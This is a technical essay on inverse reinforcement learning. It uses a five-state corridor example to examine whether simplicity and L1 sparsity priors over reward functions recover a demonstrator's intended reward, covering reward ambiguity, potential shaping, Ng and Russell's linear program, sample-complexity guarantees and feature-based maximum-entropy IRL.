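# Simplicity and sparsity priors over reward functions, and whether they favor the intended reward

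## Why one behavior fits many rewards, and what "simplest" can mean

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from its behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or move, and an algorithm searches for the behavior that collects the most reward over time. IRL starts with the behavior and infers the reward function. Biologists have used it to study animals, and engineers use it for tasks such as driving, which people find easier to demonstrate than to specify.

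*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem of inferring rewards from behavior to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the costs behind it, and to economists who tried in the 1970s to infer utility functions from choices. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for machine learning and called its central difficulty "degeneracy": a large set of reward functions explains the same behavior equally well. A method that must output a single reward function therefore needs some reason beyond the behavior itself to prefer one candidate, and a common reason is simplicity. But the simplest reward that fits is not necessarily the intended one, meaning the reward that the demonstrator pursues or the designer wants pursued.

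### A corridor with five states

Take a corridor divided into five states, numbered from 1 at the west end to 5 at the east end. In each state an agent has two actions, left and right, and an agent that moves into a wall stays put. One step is a transition (s, a, s'): the agent is in state s, takes action a and arrives in s'. A policy is a rule that selects an action in every state. The reward function R may depend on the state, on the state and action, or on the whole transition. To begin with, let it depend on the state alone, so that the agent collects R(s) for each step it spends in s. A discount factor γ, here 0.9, makes later rewards count for less, and the agent tries to maximize the discounted sum

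R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows that policy. A Markov decision process, the standard model in this field, consists of states, actions, transitions, rewards and a discount factor.

The demonstrator in this corridor always goes right. Ng and Russell found an exact test for whether a state-based reward explains such a policy, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates it. The test computes the value of each state under the observed policy, then checks that in every state the observed action leads to at least as high an expected next-state value as any other action. For the corridor, this gives five inequalities: V(2) ≥ V(1), V(3) ≥ V(1), V(4) ≥ V(2), V(5) ≥ V(3) and V(5) ≥ V(4). The feasible set contains all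 the rewards that satisfy them, and no others.

Three very different motives pass.

- **The demonstrator likes the east end.** The reward is 1 in state 5 and 0 elsewhere. Staying in state 5 forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and each step away multiplies that by 0.9, so the values from west to east are 6.561, 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. They rise all the way, and every inequality holds strictly.
- **The demonstrator dislikes the west end.** The reward is −1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere. An agent that always goes right pays the −1 at most once, so V(1) = −1 and the other values are 0. The inequalities hold, though in states 3, 4 and 5 left would do just as well as right.
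- **The demonstrator wants nothing.** The reward is 0 everywhere, all values are 0, and every policy is optimal, including this one.

Amin and Singh point out that the zero reward satisfies the inequalities for any policy in any environment, so no amount of observed behavior can remove it from the feasible set.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

Some of this ambiguity is a matter of units. If R explains the demonstrator's behavior, so does 2R, and so does R plus a constant that the agent receives in every state. Amin and Singh call this representational ambiguity, a label they also apply to the zero reward. They regard the choice of units as superficial, since rewards such as (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same preferences. They proved that when rewards depend only on the state, positive rescaling and adding a constant are the only changes that leave optimal behavior the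 same in every environment.

Once rewards may depend on transitions, there is more room. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied bonuses that a designer adds to a reward to speed up learning, and identified a form that never changes which policies are optimal. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and set

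R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping. To see why it is harmless, add up the bonuses along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The sum telescopes because γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels likewise, and after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. With finitely many states Φ is bounded, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. Every path that starts in s₀ therefore loses exactly Φ(s₀), wherever it goes afterwards. Skalse and Abate (2024) give this version of the proof in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They conclude that every policy loses the same amount, so the whole ranking of policies is preserved, not just which ones are optimal. The proof doesn't depend on the transition probabilities,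 so it holds under any dynamics. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other form of added bonus has this guarantee.

Constants turn out to be a special case. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10c in every state yields a bonus of −9c + 10c = c on every step. (Amin and Singh's result does not conflict with this larger family, because a bonus with a varying potential depends on where the agent lands, and so the shaped reward no longer depends on the state alone.)

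Shaping can make a reward seem to express a different motive. If we shape the reward of the demonstrator who likes the east end, using the values above as the potential, every move to the right earns exactly 0 and every move to the left earns between -1.71 and -0.66, depending on the state. The original reward describes someone who likes a place, while the shaped one describes someone who dislikes moving left. Both belong to the same shaping class, the set of rewards that shaping can turn into one another. They will favor the same behavior in any layout, provided the designer also fills in the entries for moves that this corridor does not allow (a jump from state 1 to state 5 would earn 2.44).

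The remaining ambiguity is more serious because it comes from watching the demonstrator in only one environment. If the corridor reward depends on state and action, it consists of ten numbers. Five of them amount to a free choice of the values V(1) to V(5), which is the freedom shaping gives. The other five are shortfalls, meaning how much worse left is than right in each state. An observer of a perfectly optimal demonstrator learns only that no shortfall is negative. Skalse and Abate proved more generally that two rewards have the same optimal policies exactly when you can turn one into the other by picking a new value for every state and then adjusting the rewards in any way that keeps the same actions best.

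A demonstrator who makes mistakes gives more information about the reward. Cao and colleagues assume a demonstrator who values some randomness for its own sake, and so takes every action sometimes but much worse ones rarely. We can then infer from the action frequencies how much worse each action is than the best one. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries and the policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one potential per state, or five in the corridor.

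Liking the east end and disliking the west end differ in this more serious way. Suppose state 3 becomes slippery, so that an agent stepping right from there reaches state 4 half the time and slides back to state 1 the other half. An agent that likes the east end keeps trying, since there is no other way across. An agent that dislikes the west end turns back and moves between states 2 and 3 forever. Amin and Singh give a similar case in a grid maze, where an agent takes the shortest path to a square x. The only reward might be at x, or there might also be a smaller reward at a square y on the way, which the agent passes through whenever doing so adds no steps.

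Even a small change of circumstances can produce a large disagreement between rewards that fit the same behavior. Skalse and Abate measure how far apart two rewards are by how differently they rank policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. They proved that, for the standard models of a demonstrator, rewards that fit the same behavior can differ by as much as 1 after any change in the transition probabilities, however slight. The same holds for a change in the discount factor, unless actions make no difference to where the agent goes.

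The corridor shows why the discount factor matters so much. Suppose we shape the east-end reward, using γ = 0.9, with a potential of 1,000 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere. Entering state 1 then adds 900 to the reward, each step spent there subtracts 100, and leaving subtracts 1,000. For an agent with γ = 0.9, these amounts cancel once discounted, so its behavior doesn't change. For an agent with γ = 0.8, the shaping is equivalent to an extra reward of (0.9 − 0.8) × 1,000 = 100 for every step that ends in state 1, so this agent heads west from anywhere in the corridor.

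### Choosing among the rewards that fit

A rule for choosing among the candidate rewards cannot resolve this ambiguity by itself. Suppose two rewards produce the same behavior but differ in a way that matters. Any fixed rule returns the same answer for that behavior whichever reward the demonstrator has, so it must be wrong for at least one of them. Skalse and Abate formalize this in a theorem showing that the choice of rule makes no difference if a guarantee has to cover every possible true reward. Restricting the set of possible true rewards does help, but only if the demonstrator's actual reward is in that set. For example, no two rewards that are nonzero on only one transition differ by potential shaping, so limiting the set to such rewards removes that source of ambiguity. A preference for simple rewards is therefore an assumption about what demonstrators want, and its merits depend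 on what "simple" means.

Four meanings recur.

- **Few nonzero entries.** The L0 count is the number of states, transitions or features to which the reward gives a nonzero number. A reward with a low count is sparse.
- **A small L1 norm.** This is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Minimizing an L0 count can mean trying out one combination of entries after another, whereas the L1 norm fits into efficient optimization methods and often drives entries to exactly zero, so researchers use it as a stand-in.
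- **A short description.** The description length (or Kolmogorov complexity) of a reward is the length of the shortest program that outputs it in some chosen language.
- **Goal form.** Here the prior gives weight only to rewards of the form "reach this state" or "reach this condition".

Each reward in the following table explains a demonstrator who always goes right.

| Reward in states 1 to 5 | Motive | Nonzero entries | L1 norm | Formula | Goal form |
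|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | likes the east end | 1 | 1 | 1 if s = 5 | yes |
| −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | dislikes the west end | 1 | 1 | −1 if s = 1 | only as "be anywhere but 1" |
| 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 1 | likes the east end, and the middle a little | 2 | 1.5 | 1 if s = 5, 0.5 if s = 3 | no |
| −1, −1, −1, −1, 0 | wants to reach the east end soon | 4 | 4 | −1 unless s = 5 | yes, after adding 1 |
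| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | the further east the better | 5 | 15 | s | no |

The zero reward is the simplest on the first three measures. Anyone who uses them needs an extra requirement to exclude it, and that requirement may largely determine which reward is selected. The goal form excludes the zero reward from the start. In this corridor, it allows five rewards, "reach state 1" to "reach state 5", and only the last explains the behavior. It would still select "reach state 5" if the demonstrator merely disliked the west end.

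The rewards in the second and fifth rows differ only by a constant, so they express the same preferences, yet one has a single nonzero entry and the other has four. The number of nonzero entries therefore depends on how someone wrote the reward down as well as on what it favors. One response is to search for the sparsest reward in a whole shaping class, but any sparsity score for a single reward still depends on where zero is set.

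The measures also disagree. "The further east the better" is the least sparse reward in the table, yet it has the shortest formula apart from zero. In a corridor of a thousand states, its formula would still be one symbol, but it would have a thousand nonzero entries. A reward for three arbitrary states in that corridor has only three nonzero entries, but its description must list three positions at about ten bits each. Short descriptions also allow quite different kinds of reward, such as a reward of 1 for doing whatever the demonstrator does. The ordering by description length also depends on the language. In a language with a single symbol for "the east end", the second row's description would be as short as the last row's.

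### The L1 penalty as a prior belief

The L1 penalty has a standard reading as a belief about rewards. Suppose that before seeing any behavior an observer treats the entries of R as independent draws from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides:

p(R(s)) = (1/2b) · exp(−|R(s)|/b).

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reward given the behavior is proportional to the probability of the behavior given the reward, times the prior. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

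log p(R | behavior) = log p(behavior | R) − (1/b) · Σ|R(s)| + constant.

The most probable reward therefore maximizes fit minus λ times the L1 norm, where λ = 1/b, so a narrower prior gives a heavier penalty.

However, a reward drawn from a Laplace distribution almost surely has no entry equal to zero. The sparsity appears only in the single most probable answer, so an observer who really believes that most entries are zero holds a different prior.

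The scale of the reward causes a further difficulty. If the demonstrator is optimal and breaks ties by tossing a coin, always going right has probability 1 under the east-end reward, 1/8 under the west-end reward, which leaves three states tied, and 1/32 under the zero reward. So the fit term does count against the zero reward. But a reward of 0.001 in state 5 fits the behavior exactly as well as a reward of 1, and the prior gives it higher probability. Any reward that makes right strictly best in every state can be shrunk toward zero in this way, and in the limit the prior hardly distinguishes between such rewards. An L1 penalty selects a definite reward only when another assumption fixes the scale, such as a known rate of mistakes. Ng and Russell's linear program fixes it by limiting the size of the reward and adding a term that favors a wide gap between the demonstrated action and the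 next best.

### When a wrong choice matters

A preference for simplicity can be judged by whether it selects the intended reward and, if not, whether the difference changes behavior anywhere. If the two rewards differ only by positive rescaling and potential shaping, behavior stays the same under any dynamics, as long as the discount factor doesn't change. If they share only the optimal policy in the observed environment, the difference is harmless to an engineer who wants a machine to repeat the demonstration there. Skalse and Abate distinguish that use of IRL from attempts to learn what a person really wants, where the result has to hold up in situations the person never demonstrated.

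Suppose a method infers a reward of 1 in state 5 and 0 elsewhere. If the demonstrator's true reward is −1 everywhere except at the east end, where it is 0, the inferred reward is wrong in every state but leads to the same behavior in any corridor. If the demonstrator instead values state 5 and, slightly, the middle state, the inferred reward looks nearly right but can lead to different behavior. With a wall between states 4 and 5, a demonstrator on the west side keeps returning to state 3, while an agent with the inferred reward has no reason to prefer any state there to another.

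## The L1 penalty in the first IRL algorithm

Ng and Russell gave the first algorithm that selects a single reward from the feasible set, and it included a preference for simple rewards. The algorithm is a linear program, meaning that it maximizes a linear score subject to linear inequalities, and standard software can solve it exactly. Its inputs are the demonstrator's policy and the transition probabilities. The corridor is small enough to solve by hand, and doing so shows that something other than the complexity penalty often determines which reward the program selects.

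### The optimality condition

Suppose the demonstrator takes action a* in every state. (This loses nothing, because we can rename the actions state by state.) Let P_a* be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a* leads from state i to state j, and let P_a be the same for another action a. Write R and V as columns of numbers, one per state. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever a* leads, so

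V = R + γP_a*V, and hence V = (I − γP_a*)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1. It equals the sum I + γP_a* + γ²P_a*² + …, so its entry in row i and column j is the discounted number of steps that an agent starting in i will spend in j.

Now let the agent deviate once, taking a on this step and a* ever after. That is worth R + γP_aV. Cevher (2020), in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives a short proof that starts here. A policy is optimal exactly when no single deviation pays, which means that R + γP_a*V ≥ R + γP_aV in every state. The agent collects R either way, so R cancels. Dividing by γ and substituting for V leaves Ng and Russell's condition:

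(P_a* − P_a)(I − γP_a*)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a other than a*.

Each row is one inequality about one state. Its coefficients are the extra discounted steps that the agent will spend in each state if it follows the demonstrator now instead of deviating. In state 4 of the corridor, going right means 10 discounted steps in state 5. Going left first means 1 step in state 3, 0.9 in state 4 and 8.1 in state 5. The inequality for state 4 is therefore

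1.9R(5) − 0.9R(4) − R(3) ≥ 0.

### What the program adds

The condition describes the feasible set without choosing from it. To choose, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposes what its abstract calls "natural heuristics". The program looks for the R that maximizes

Σ_s min_{a ≠ a*} [(P_a*(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a*)⁻¹R] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|,

subject to the optimality condition and to −R_max ≤ R(s) ≤ R_max in every state. Here P_a(s) is the row of P_a for state s.

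The first sum is the margin, which adds up over all states how much worse the best alternative is than the demonstrated action (leaving out a common factor of γ). It is included to rule out the zero reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the 2000 paper, Vaidyanath explains that requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one would be simpler but wouldn't suffice, because rewards arbitrarily close to zero would still pass. Maximizing the margin pushes the reward away from zero, but it also assumes that the demonstrator's alternatives were much worse. Optimal behavior gives no evidence for this, since a perfectly rational demonstrator goes right whether going left is worse by 5 or by 0.05.

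Without the bound on R, the program might have no maximum, because doubling R doubles the margin. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, point out that the size of the bound sets the scale of the nonzero entries but doesn't affect which entries are nonzero.

The L1 penalty has the weakest justification of the three. The Gradient's 2018 explainer *Learning from humans* compares it to regularization in supervised learning, where a penalty on large weights keeps a model simple. Slides from a Brown University course (2024) introduce it by saying that one "may want a sparse R". Neither source gives a reason to think that demonstrators have sparse rewards. The penalty does have one useful side effect, which is to fix where zero lies, though by a convention unrelated to the demonstrator. Adding a constant to every entry of the reward changes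 the L1 norm but no margin, so among rewards that differ by a constant, the program selects the one whose median entry is zero, provided the bound leaves room for it.

The minimum over actions and the absolute value are nonlinear, but each can be made linear by adding one variable per state. Zhu and colleagues wrote the linear program in this form for a general-purpose solver, in about thirty lines of code.

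Ng and Russell tried their method on a 5×5 grid. According to Shaz-5's public reimplementation, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, the agent starts in the lower-left square and heads for the upper-right one, where it stays, and each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction instead. The Gradient reproduces the original figures, in which the estimated reward becomes simpler as λ rises. The experiment showed that the method could work. But the true reward was nonzero in only one square, which is as sparse as a nonzero reward can be, so the experiment could not show how the penalty affects the reward inferred from a demonstrator with more complicated preferences.

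### The corridor in full

Return to the demonstrator who always goes right, with γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1. There is only one alternative action, so the minimum drops out and the five margins are

V(2) − V(1), V(3) − V(1), V(4) − V(2), V(5) − V(3) and V(5) − V(4).

Added together, they cancel down to 2V(5) − 2V(1). Since V(5) = 10R(5) and V(1) = R(1) + 0.9R(2) + 0.81R(3) + 0.729R(4) + 6.561R(5), the total margin is

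−2R(1) − 1.8R(2) − 1.62R(3) − 1.458R(4) + 6.878R(5).

The penalty subtracts λ|R(s)| for each state, so we can choose each entry of R separately. Setting R(1) to −1 adds 2 to the objective and subtracts λ, so it helps only if λ is below 2. Every other state has a threshold that we can find the same way. An entry is set to the bound if its gain exceeds its penalty, and to zero otherwise.

| λ | Reward in states 1 to 5 | Nonzero entries | Total margin |
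|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.458 | −1, −1, −1, −1, 1 | 5 | 13.756 |
| 1.458 to 1.62 | −1, −1, −1, 0, 1 | 4 | 12.298 |
| 1.62 to 1.8 | −1, −1, 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 10.678 |
| 1.8 to 2 | −1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 8.878 |
| 2 to 6.878 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 6.878 |
| above 6.878 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

This calculation leaves out the optimality condition, but the condition still holds because every nonzero reward in the table gives values that rise from west to east. At a threshold, the rewards on either side tie.

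The five-entry reward and the one-entry reward express the same preferences, because doubling the one-entry reward and subtracting 1 everywhere gives the five-entry reward in the top row. Going from the least sparse answer to the sparsest nonzero one therefore does not change behavior in any layout. The answers in between do differ, because they penalize only some of the western states. If a wall separates states 4 and 5, an agent on the west side with the four-entry reward will go to state 4 and push against the wall, while an agent with either the five-entry or the one-entry reward has no preference among states 1 to 4. If the demonstrator only likes the east end, a moderate penalty does worse than either a very small one or a large one.

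The result also depends on whether rewards can be negative. Suppose the observer knows they can't, an assumption that Zhu and colleagues allow for and build into their code for tuning λ. The first four coefficients are negative, so the corresponding rewards are zero even when λ is zero. The margin and the bound are then enough to produce a one-state reward, and the L1 penalty changes nothing until it sets the reward at the east end to zero too.

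### Two wrong answers from the same data

Suppose the demonstrator actually dislikes the west end, with a reward of −1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere. They are indifferent in states 3, 4 and 5, but may move right in those states out of habit. The program receives the same policy as before, so it returns the same answer, which for any λ between 2 and 6.878 is a preference for the east end.

The L1 penalty can't favor the inferred reward over the true one, because both have one nonzero entry and an L1 norm of 1. They differ in margin, which is 6.878 for the inferred reward and 2 for the true one. The true reward's margin is lower because the demonstrator's action ties with an alternative in three states.

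The error matters in the corridor where state 3 is slippery. A machine that starts in state 3 with the inferred reward lands in state 1 once on average before it gets across, whereas the demonstrator would have turned back.

The other demonstrator has rewards of 1 in state 5 (the east end), 0.2 in state 3 (the middle) and 0 elsewhere. Going right is strictly best in every state, so the policy is again the same, and for λ between 2 and 6.878 the inferred reward for the middle state is 0. This is partly because a reward of 0.2 there would add 0.2λ to the penalty. It would also lower the total margin by 1.62 × 0.2 = 0.324, because reward in the middle raises V(1) and leaves V(5) unchanged. When λ is below 1.62, the program gives the middle state a reward of −1, even though the demonstrator values that state.

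A demonstrator could value the middle of this corridor almost twice as much as the east end and still always go right. With R(4) = 0, the inequality for state 4 requires R(3) ≤ 1.9R(5), and the other inequalities are no stricter. An agent can't stand still in the middle, so it can collect the reward there only on every other step, while at the east end it collects on every step. For this demonstrator too, the program would return the one-state reward at the east end.

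### Choosing the size of the penalty

The program needs a value for λ, and the corridor shows how much depends on it. According to Vaidyanath, Ng and Russell already described a critical value above which the answer is zero and below which it stays well away from zero, and recommended a λ just below it. Zhu and colleagues supplied a formula. Let J(R) be the total margin with its sign reversed, so that the program minimizes J(R) + λ Σ|R(s)|. Then

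λ_max = inf { max_s |z_s| : z ∈ ∂J(0) },

where ∂J(0) is the set of subgradients of J at the zero reward. A subgradient is a list of slopes, one per state. There may be several such lists because J has a kink wherever two alternative actions are equally good.

If some list of slopes contains no number larger than λ in absolute value, then moving away from zero increases the margin by no more than it increases the penalty. Because J is convex, a larger move does no better than a small one, so zero is optimal. The corridor has only one alternative action, so J is linear and has one list of slopes, (2, 1.8, 1.62, 1.458, −6.878). The largest absolute value is 6.878, which agrees with the table.

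Zhu and colleagues describe the reward just below λ_max as the "simplest" one for the given data. They recommend finding it by bisection, which means solving the program for a trial λ, checking whether the answer is zero, and halving the interval accordingly. Bisection is preferable to the formula because the formula leaves out the optimality condition, so it guarantees a zero answer above λ_max but not a nonzero one below it.

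A different demonstrator in the corridor shows the gap. This one goes left in states 1 and 2 and right in states 3, 4 and 5, as someone who likes both ends might. The total margin is now

2R(1) − 2R(2) − 2R(3) − 1.8R(4) + 3.8R(5),

so λ_max is 3.8. But a reward at the east end alone would draw the agent east from state 2, contradicting the behavior. The inequality for state 2 requires 10R(1) ≥ R(3) + 0.9R(4) + 8.1R(5), and the cheapest way to satisfy it is to put 0.81 at the west end for every 1 at the east end. That pair has a margin of 3.8 + 1.62 = 5.42 and an L1 norm of 1.81. The ratio is about 2.99, and above that value of λ the answer is already zero.

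With the penalty weight just below 2.99, the program returns a reward of 0.81 in state 1 and 1 in state 5, even if the demonstrator likes the two ends equally. The penalty has shrunk the west-end reward to the smallest amount that still fits the demonstration. At that amount, an agent in state 2 is indifferent between left and right, so a machine trained on this reward might not reproduce the demonstration. A sparser reward, −1 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere, explains the same behavior, though it leaves ties in states 2, 4 and 5. The program returns the two-entry reward instead because its margin is 2.99 per unit of L1 norm, compared with 2 for the sparser one.

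### How close the recovered rewards come

Zhu and colleagues tested the program on a 16×16 grid with five actions (the four directions and staying put) and a 10% chance of a random move. They gave it the full optimal policy and bounded rewards by 100. They set λ to 2, so this run does not test the advice about λ_max. The solver took 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, and the optimal policies under the two rewards agreed in 94% of states.

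Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two rewards treated as vectors. It is 1 for rewards that differ only by a positive factor, and the experimenters note that it should be near 0 for a random reward. A score of 0.85 is clearly better than chance, but it is hard to tell from the score whether the program found what the demonstrator wanted. In the corridor, the rewards (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and (−1, −1, −1, −1, 0) express the same preferences, yet their cosine similarity is 0. For the demonstrator who also liked the middle, the one-state answer scores 0.98, although it omits the preference that would guide behavior if the east end became unreachable.

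The program requires every demonstrated action to be optimal under the recovered reward, so one would expect 100% rather than 94%. The gap probably comes from ties like the one in state 2 above, where several actions are equally good and the comparison picked one other than the demonstrated action. Rounding in the solver could also contribute.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers a more direct comparison between using an L1 restriction and omitting it. The paper measured the distance from the recovered reward to the expert's, ignoring any added constant, over ten sets of demonstrations at each of four sizes, from 10 to 10,000 trajectories. Rewards from a class with limited L1 norm came much closer to the expert's than rewards from the other class tested. The paper attributes this to the sparsity induced by the L1 restriction,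 which it says helps "in this setting". One would expect this result when the expert's reward is itself sparse, and it gives no reason to expect the same for experts whose rewards are not.

### When the demonstrator changes goals

A demonstrator may pursue one simple goal after another. Suppose someone carries boxes back and forth along the corridor, pausing for a step at each end by leaning against the wall. Over time, the record shows them taking both actions, left and right, in every state. For a single reward to make every recorded action optimal, the two actions in each state must lead to states of equal value. These equalities link all five states, so all the values are equal and the reward is constant. Among constant rewards, the L1 penalty selects zero.

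Zhu and colleagues warn that in such cases, which they say arise in many behavioral experiments on animals, the program is likely to return a reward of zero, implying that the demonstrator wants nothing. This can happen even when the demonstrator's reward at any moment is as sparse as possible, because the program requires one reward to explain all the behavior. No choice of λ fixes this.

Their remedy is to cut the record into segments and solve a separate program for each, using only the states visited in that segment. They tested it on a simulated snake in a 48×48 grid that chased one rewarded square at a time. The reward changed location 48 times over 2,022 actions. The square with the largest estimated reward was the true one in every segment, and the predicted actions matched 94% of the snake's. However, they supplied the times when the subgoal changed, so the method did not have to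 infer them.

### A version with a guarantee

The 2000 program assumes the observer knows the transition probabilities. An observer who estimates them from data may find a reward that makes the demonstrator optimal in the estimated environment but not in the real one. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the program so they could prove how much data is enough to prevent this.

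They began with geometry. Each inequality in the optimality condition has one coefficient per state, so we can plot it as a point in a space with one dimension per state. A reward fits the behavior when all these points lie on one side of a plane through the origin, or on the plane itself, with R perpendicular to the plane. Everything depends on where the origin lies relative to the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points:

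- In Regime 1 the origin is inside the hull. No such plane exists, and no nonzero reward explains the policy.
- In Regime 2 the origin is on the boundary. Some nonzero reward explains the policy, but only with ties.
- In Regime 3 the origin is outside. Infinitely many rewards explain the policy, even after we disregard scale, and some make it strictly optimal.

Read literally, Regime 1 is empty, because a constant nonzero reward makes every policy optimal. The classification makes sense once we set constants aside.

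With that correction, 30 of the corridor's 2⁵ = 32 deterministic policies are strictly optimal for some reward, so finding a reward that makes the demonstrator optimal is a modest achievement. Each policy amounts to five comparisons of values: state 1 with 2, 1 with 3, 2 with 4, 3 with 5, and 4 with 5. We can choose the values freely, since the reward R = V − γP_a*V produces them. The comparisons link the five states in a ring, so they conflict only if they all point the same way around it. This happens for two policies, one of which stays in state 1, shuttles between 2 and 3, and shuttles between 4 and 5.

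Komanduru and Honorio restrict themselves to Regime 3. In Regime 2, the slightest error in the estimated probabilities can tip the problem into another regime, and no finite amount of data rules that out. Their program is

minimize Σ_s |R(s)|, subject to a margin of at least 1 over every alternative action in every state.

This is an L1 version of the support vector machine, a standard method for separating points with a plane. The number 1 sets the scale and excludes the zero reward, so the program needs neither λ nor a bound.

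For the demonstrator who always goes right, the two programs give different rewards. A reward at the east end alone would have to be 1/0.729 ≈ 1.372 to produce a margin of 1 in state 1, where the east end is far away and heavily discounted. A reward of 1 at the east end (state 5) and −0.271 at the west end (state 1) produces the same margin with an L1 norm of 1.271, the smallest of any reward that does so. Both programs use an L1 norm to favor simple rewards, but their results differ because they define the margin differently.

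The proof shows that a small L1 norm also limits the effect of estimation errors. Let ε be the largest error in any coefficient of the inequalities. If the program's answer has a margin of at least 1 in the estimated environment, its margin in the real one is at least 1 − ε Σ|R(s)|. Let β be the largest margin that a reward with an L1 norm of 1 can achieve in every state at once (about 0.79 in the corridor). The program's answer has a norm of at most 1/(β − ε), so its real margin cannot be negative if ε is at most β/2. This is a good reason to minimize the L1 norm, whether demonstrators' rewards are simple or complicated.

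The rest of the proof works out how much data makes ε that small. In the published version, Komanduru and Honorio show that it is enough to have

m ≥ (64/αβ²) · [((d − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²]² · log(4nk/δ)

samples for the guarantee to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. There are n states and k actions, d is the largest number of states to which any one move can lead, and every state must be reachable from the starting state in one step with probability at least α. With β and γ fixed, the requirement grows like d² log(nk). An earlier version of the paper had n in place of d, which is much worse for large environments where each move leads to only a few places.

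The experiments used 30 randomly generated environments with 5 states and 5 actions, and 30 with 7 of each, all with γ = 0.1 and β ≈ 0.0032. For each environment, the experimenters estimated the transition probabilities from samples, gave the same estimates to each method, and checked whether the resulting reward satisfied all the inequalities under the true probabilities. The new program succeeded almost 100% of the time once it had slightly more data than the theorem requires. The 2000 program fell far behind. In the 7-state environments, three other methods also fell far behind, including a Bayesian one with a Laplace prior, so a preference for a small L1 norm was not enough for success.

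The test suited the new program well. With 5 states and 5 actions there are 20 inequalities, and violating any one counts as failure. The 2000 program maximizes the total margin and tolerates ties in individual states, so a small estimation error can turn a tie into a violation. The discount factor also made the task easier, because an agent with γ = 0.1 gives little weight to rewards beyond its next step. With 5 states, d = 5 and the same β, the bound would require about 70,000 times as many samples at γ = 0.9 as at γ = 0.1.

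Neither the theorem nor the experiment concerns the intended reward. The experimenters specified a policy for each environment and did not compare the learned rewards with any reward that a demonstrator was pursuing. Komanduru and Honorio guarantee that the demonstrated policy is optimal under the learned reward in the real environment. For the corridor demonstrator who dislikes only the west end, the program's answer meets that guarantee but also gives the east end a positive reward. More data would not help, because the true reward leaves ties between actions in states 3, 4 and 5. It therefore can't meet the required margin of 1 at any scale, and the program can never return it.

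## L1 penalties that select reward features

A table with one reward per state becomes unmanageable in a large environment, and it gives no values for states that the demonstrator's environment lacked. Many IRL methods therefore write the reward as a weighted sum of features:

R(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a).

Each feature φ_j measures something about a step, such as speed or the distance to the nearest car, and its weight θ_j is how much the demonstrator likes or dislikes it. The observer knows the features and infers the weights. A sparse reward now means one with few nonzero weights. (A table of state rewards is the special case with one feature per state.)

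Sparsity is more plausible in feature weights than in a table of rewards. In the corridor, "the further east the better" needs five nonzero table entries, but only one nonzero weight if position is a feature. Using sparse weights means assuming that the demonstrator cares about only a few of the features the observer thought to measure. Whether an L1 penalty finds those few depends on what the demonstrations test, and to some extent on how the observer measured the features.

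### Matching averages to within a tolerance

The most common setting for such rewards is maximum-entropy IRL. Suppose the environment is deterministic and every demonstration has the same length. Let Φ(τ) be the list of feature totals along a trajectory τ. The model assumes that the demonstrator follows τ with probability

P(τ) = exp(θ·Φ(τ)) / Z(θ),

where θ·Φ(τ) is the total reward and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·Φ(τ)) over all possible trajectories. Better trajectories are more likely, but mistakes happen.

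The same model also follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Let Φ̄ be the average of Φ over the demonstrations. Many probability distributions over trajectories give Φ this average, and the principle selects the one closest to uniform. Gleave and Toyer (2022) show in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward weights are then Lagrange multipliers, one for each component of Φ̄. They recommend using causal entropy in stochastic environments, because maximizing ordinary entropy favors actions with uncertain outcomes. The two methods are equivalent in deterministic environments.

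An exact match asks too much of a finite sample, since ten demonstrations will rarely show the demonstrator's long-run averages. A natural relaxation is to require only that

|E_P[Φ_j] − Φ̄_j| ≤ λ for every feature j.

Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, give a general theory of such relaxations. They wanted to predict where bird species live from sightings, but the mathematics also applies to trajectories. They credit Kazama and Tsujii (2003) with the case relevant here, in which the tolerance becomes an L1 penalty on the weights.

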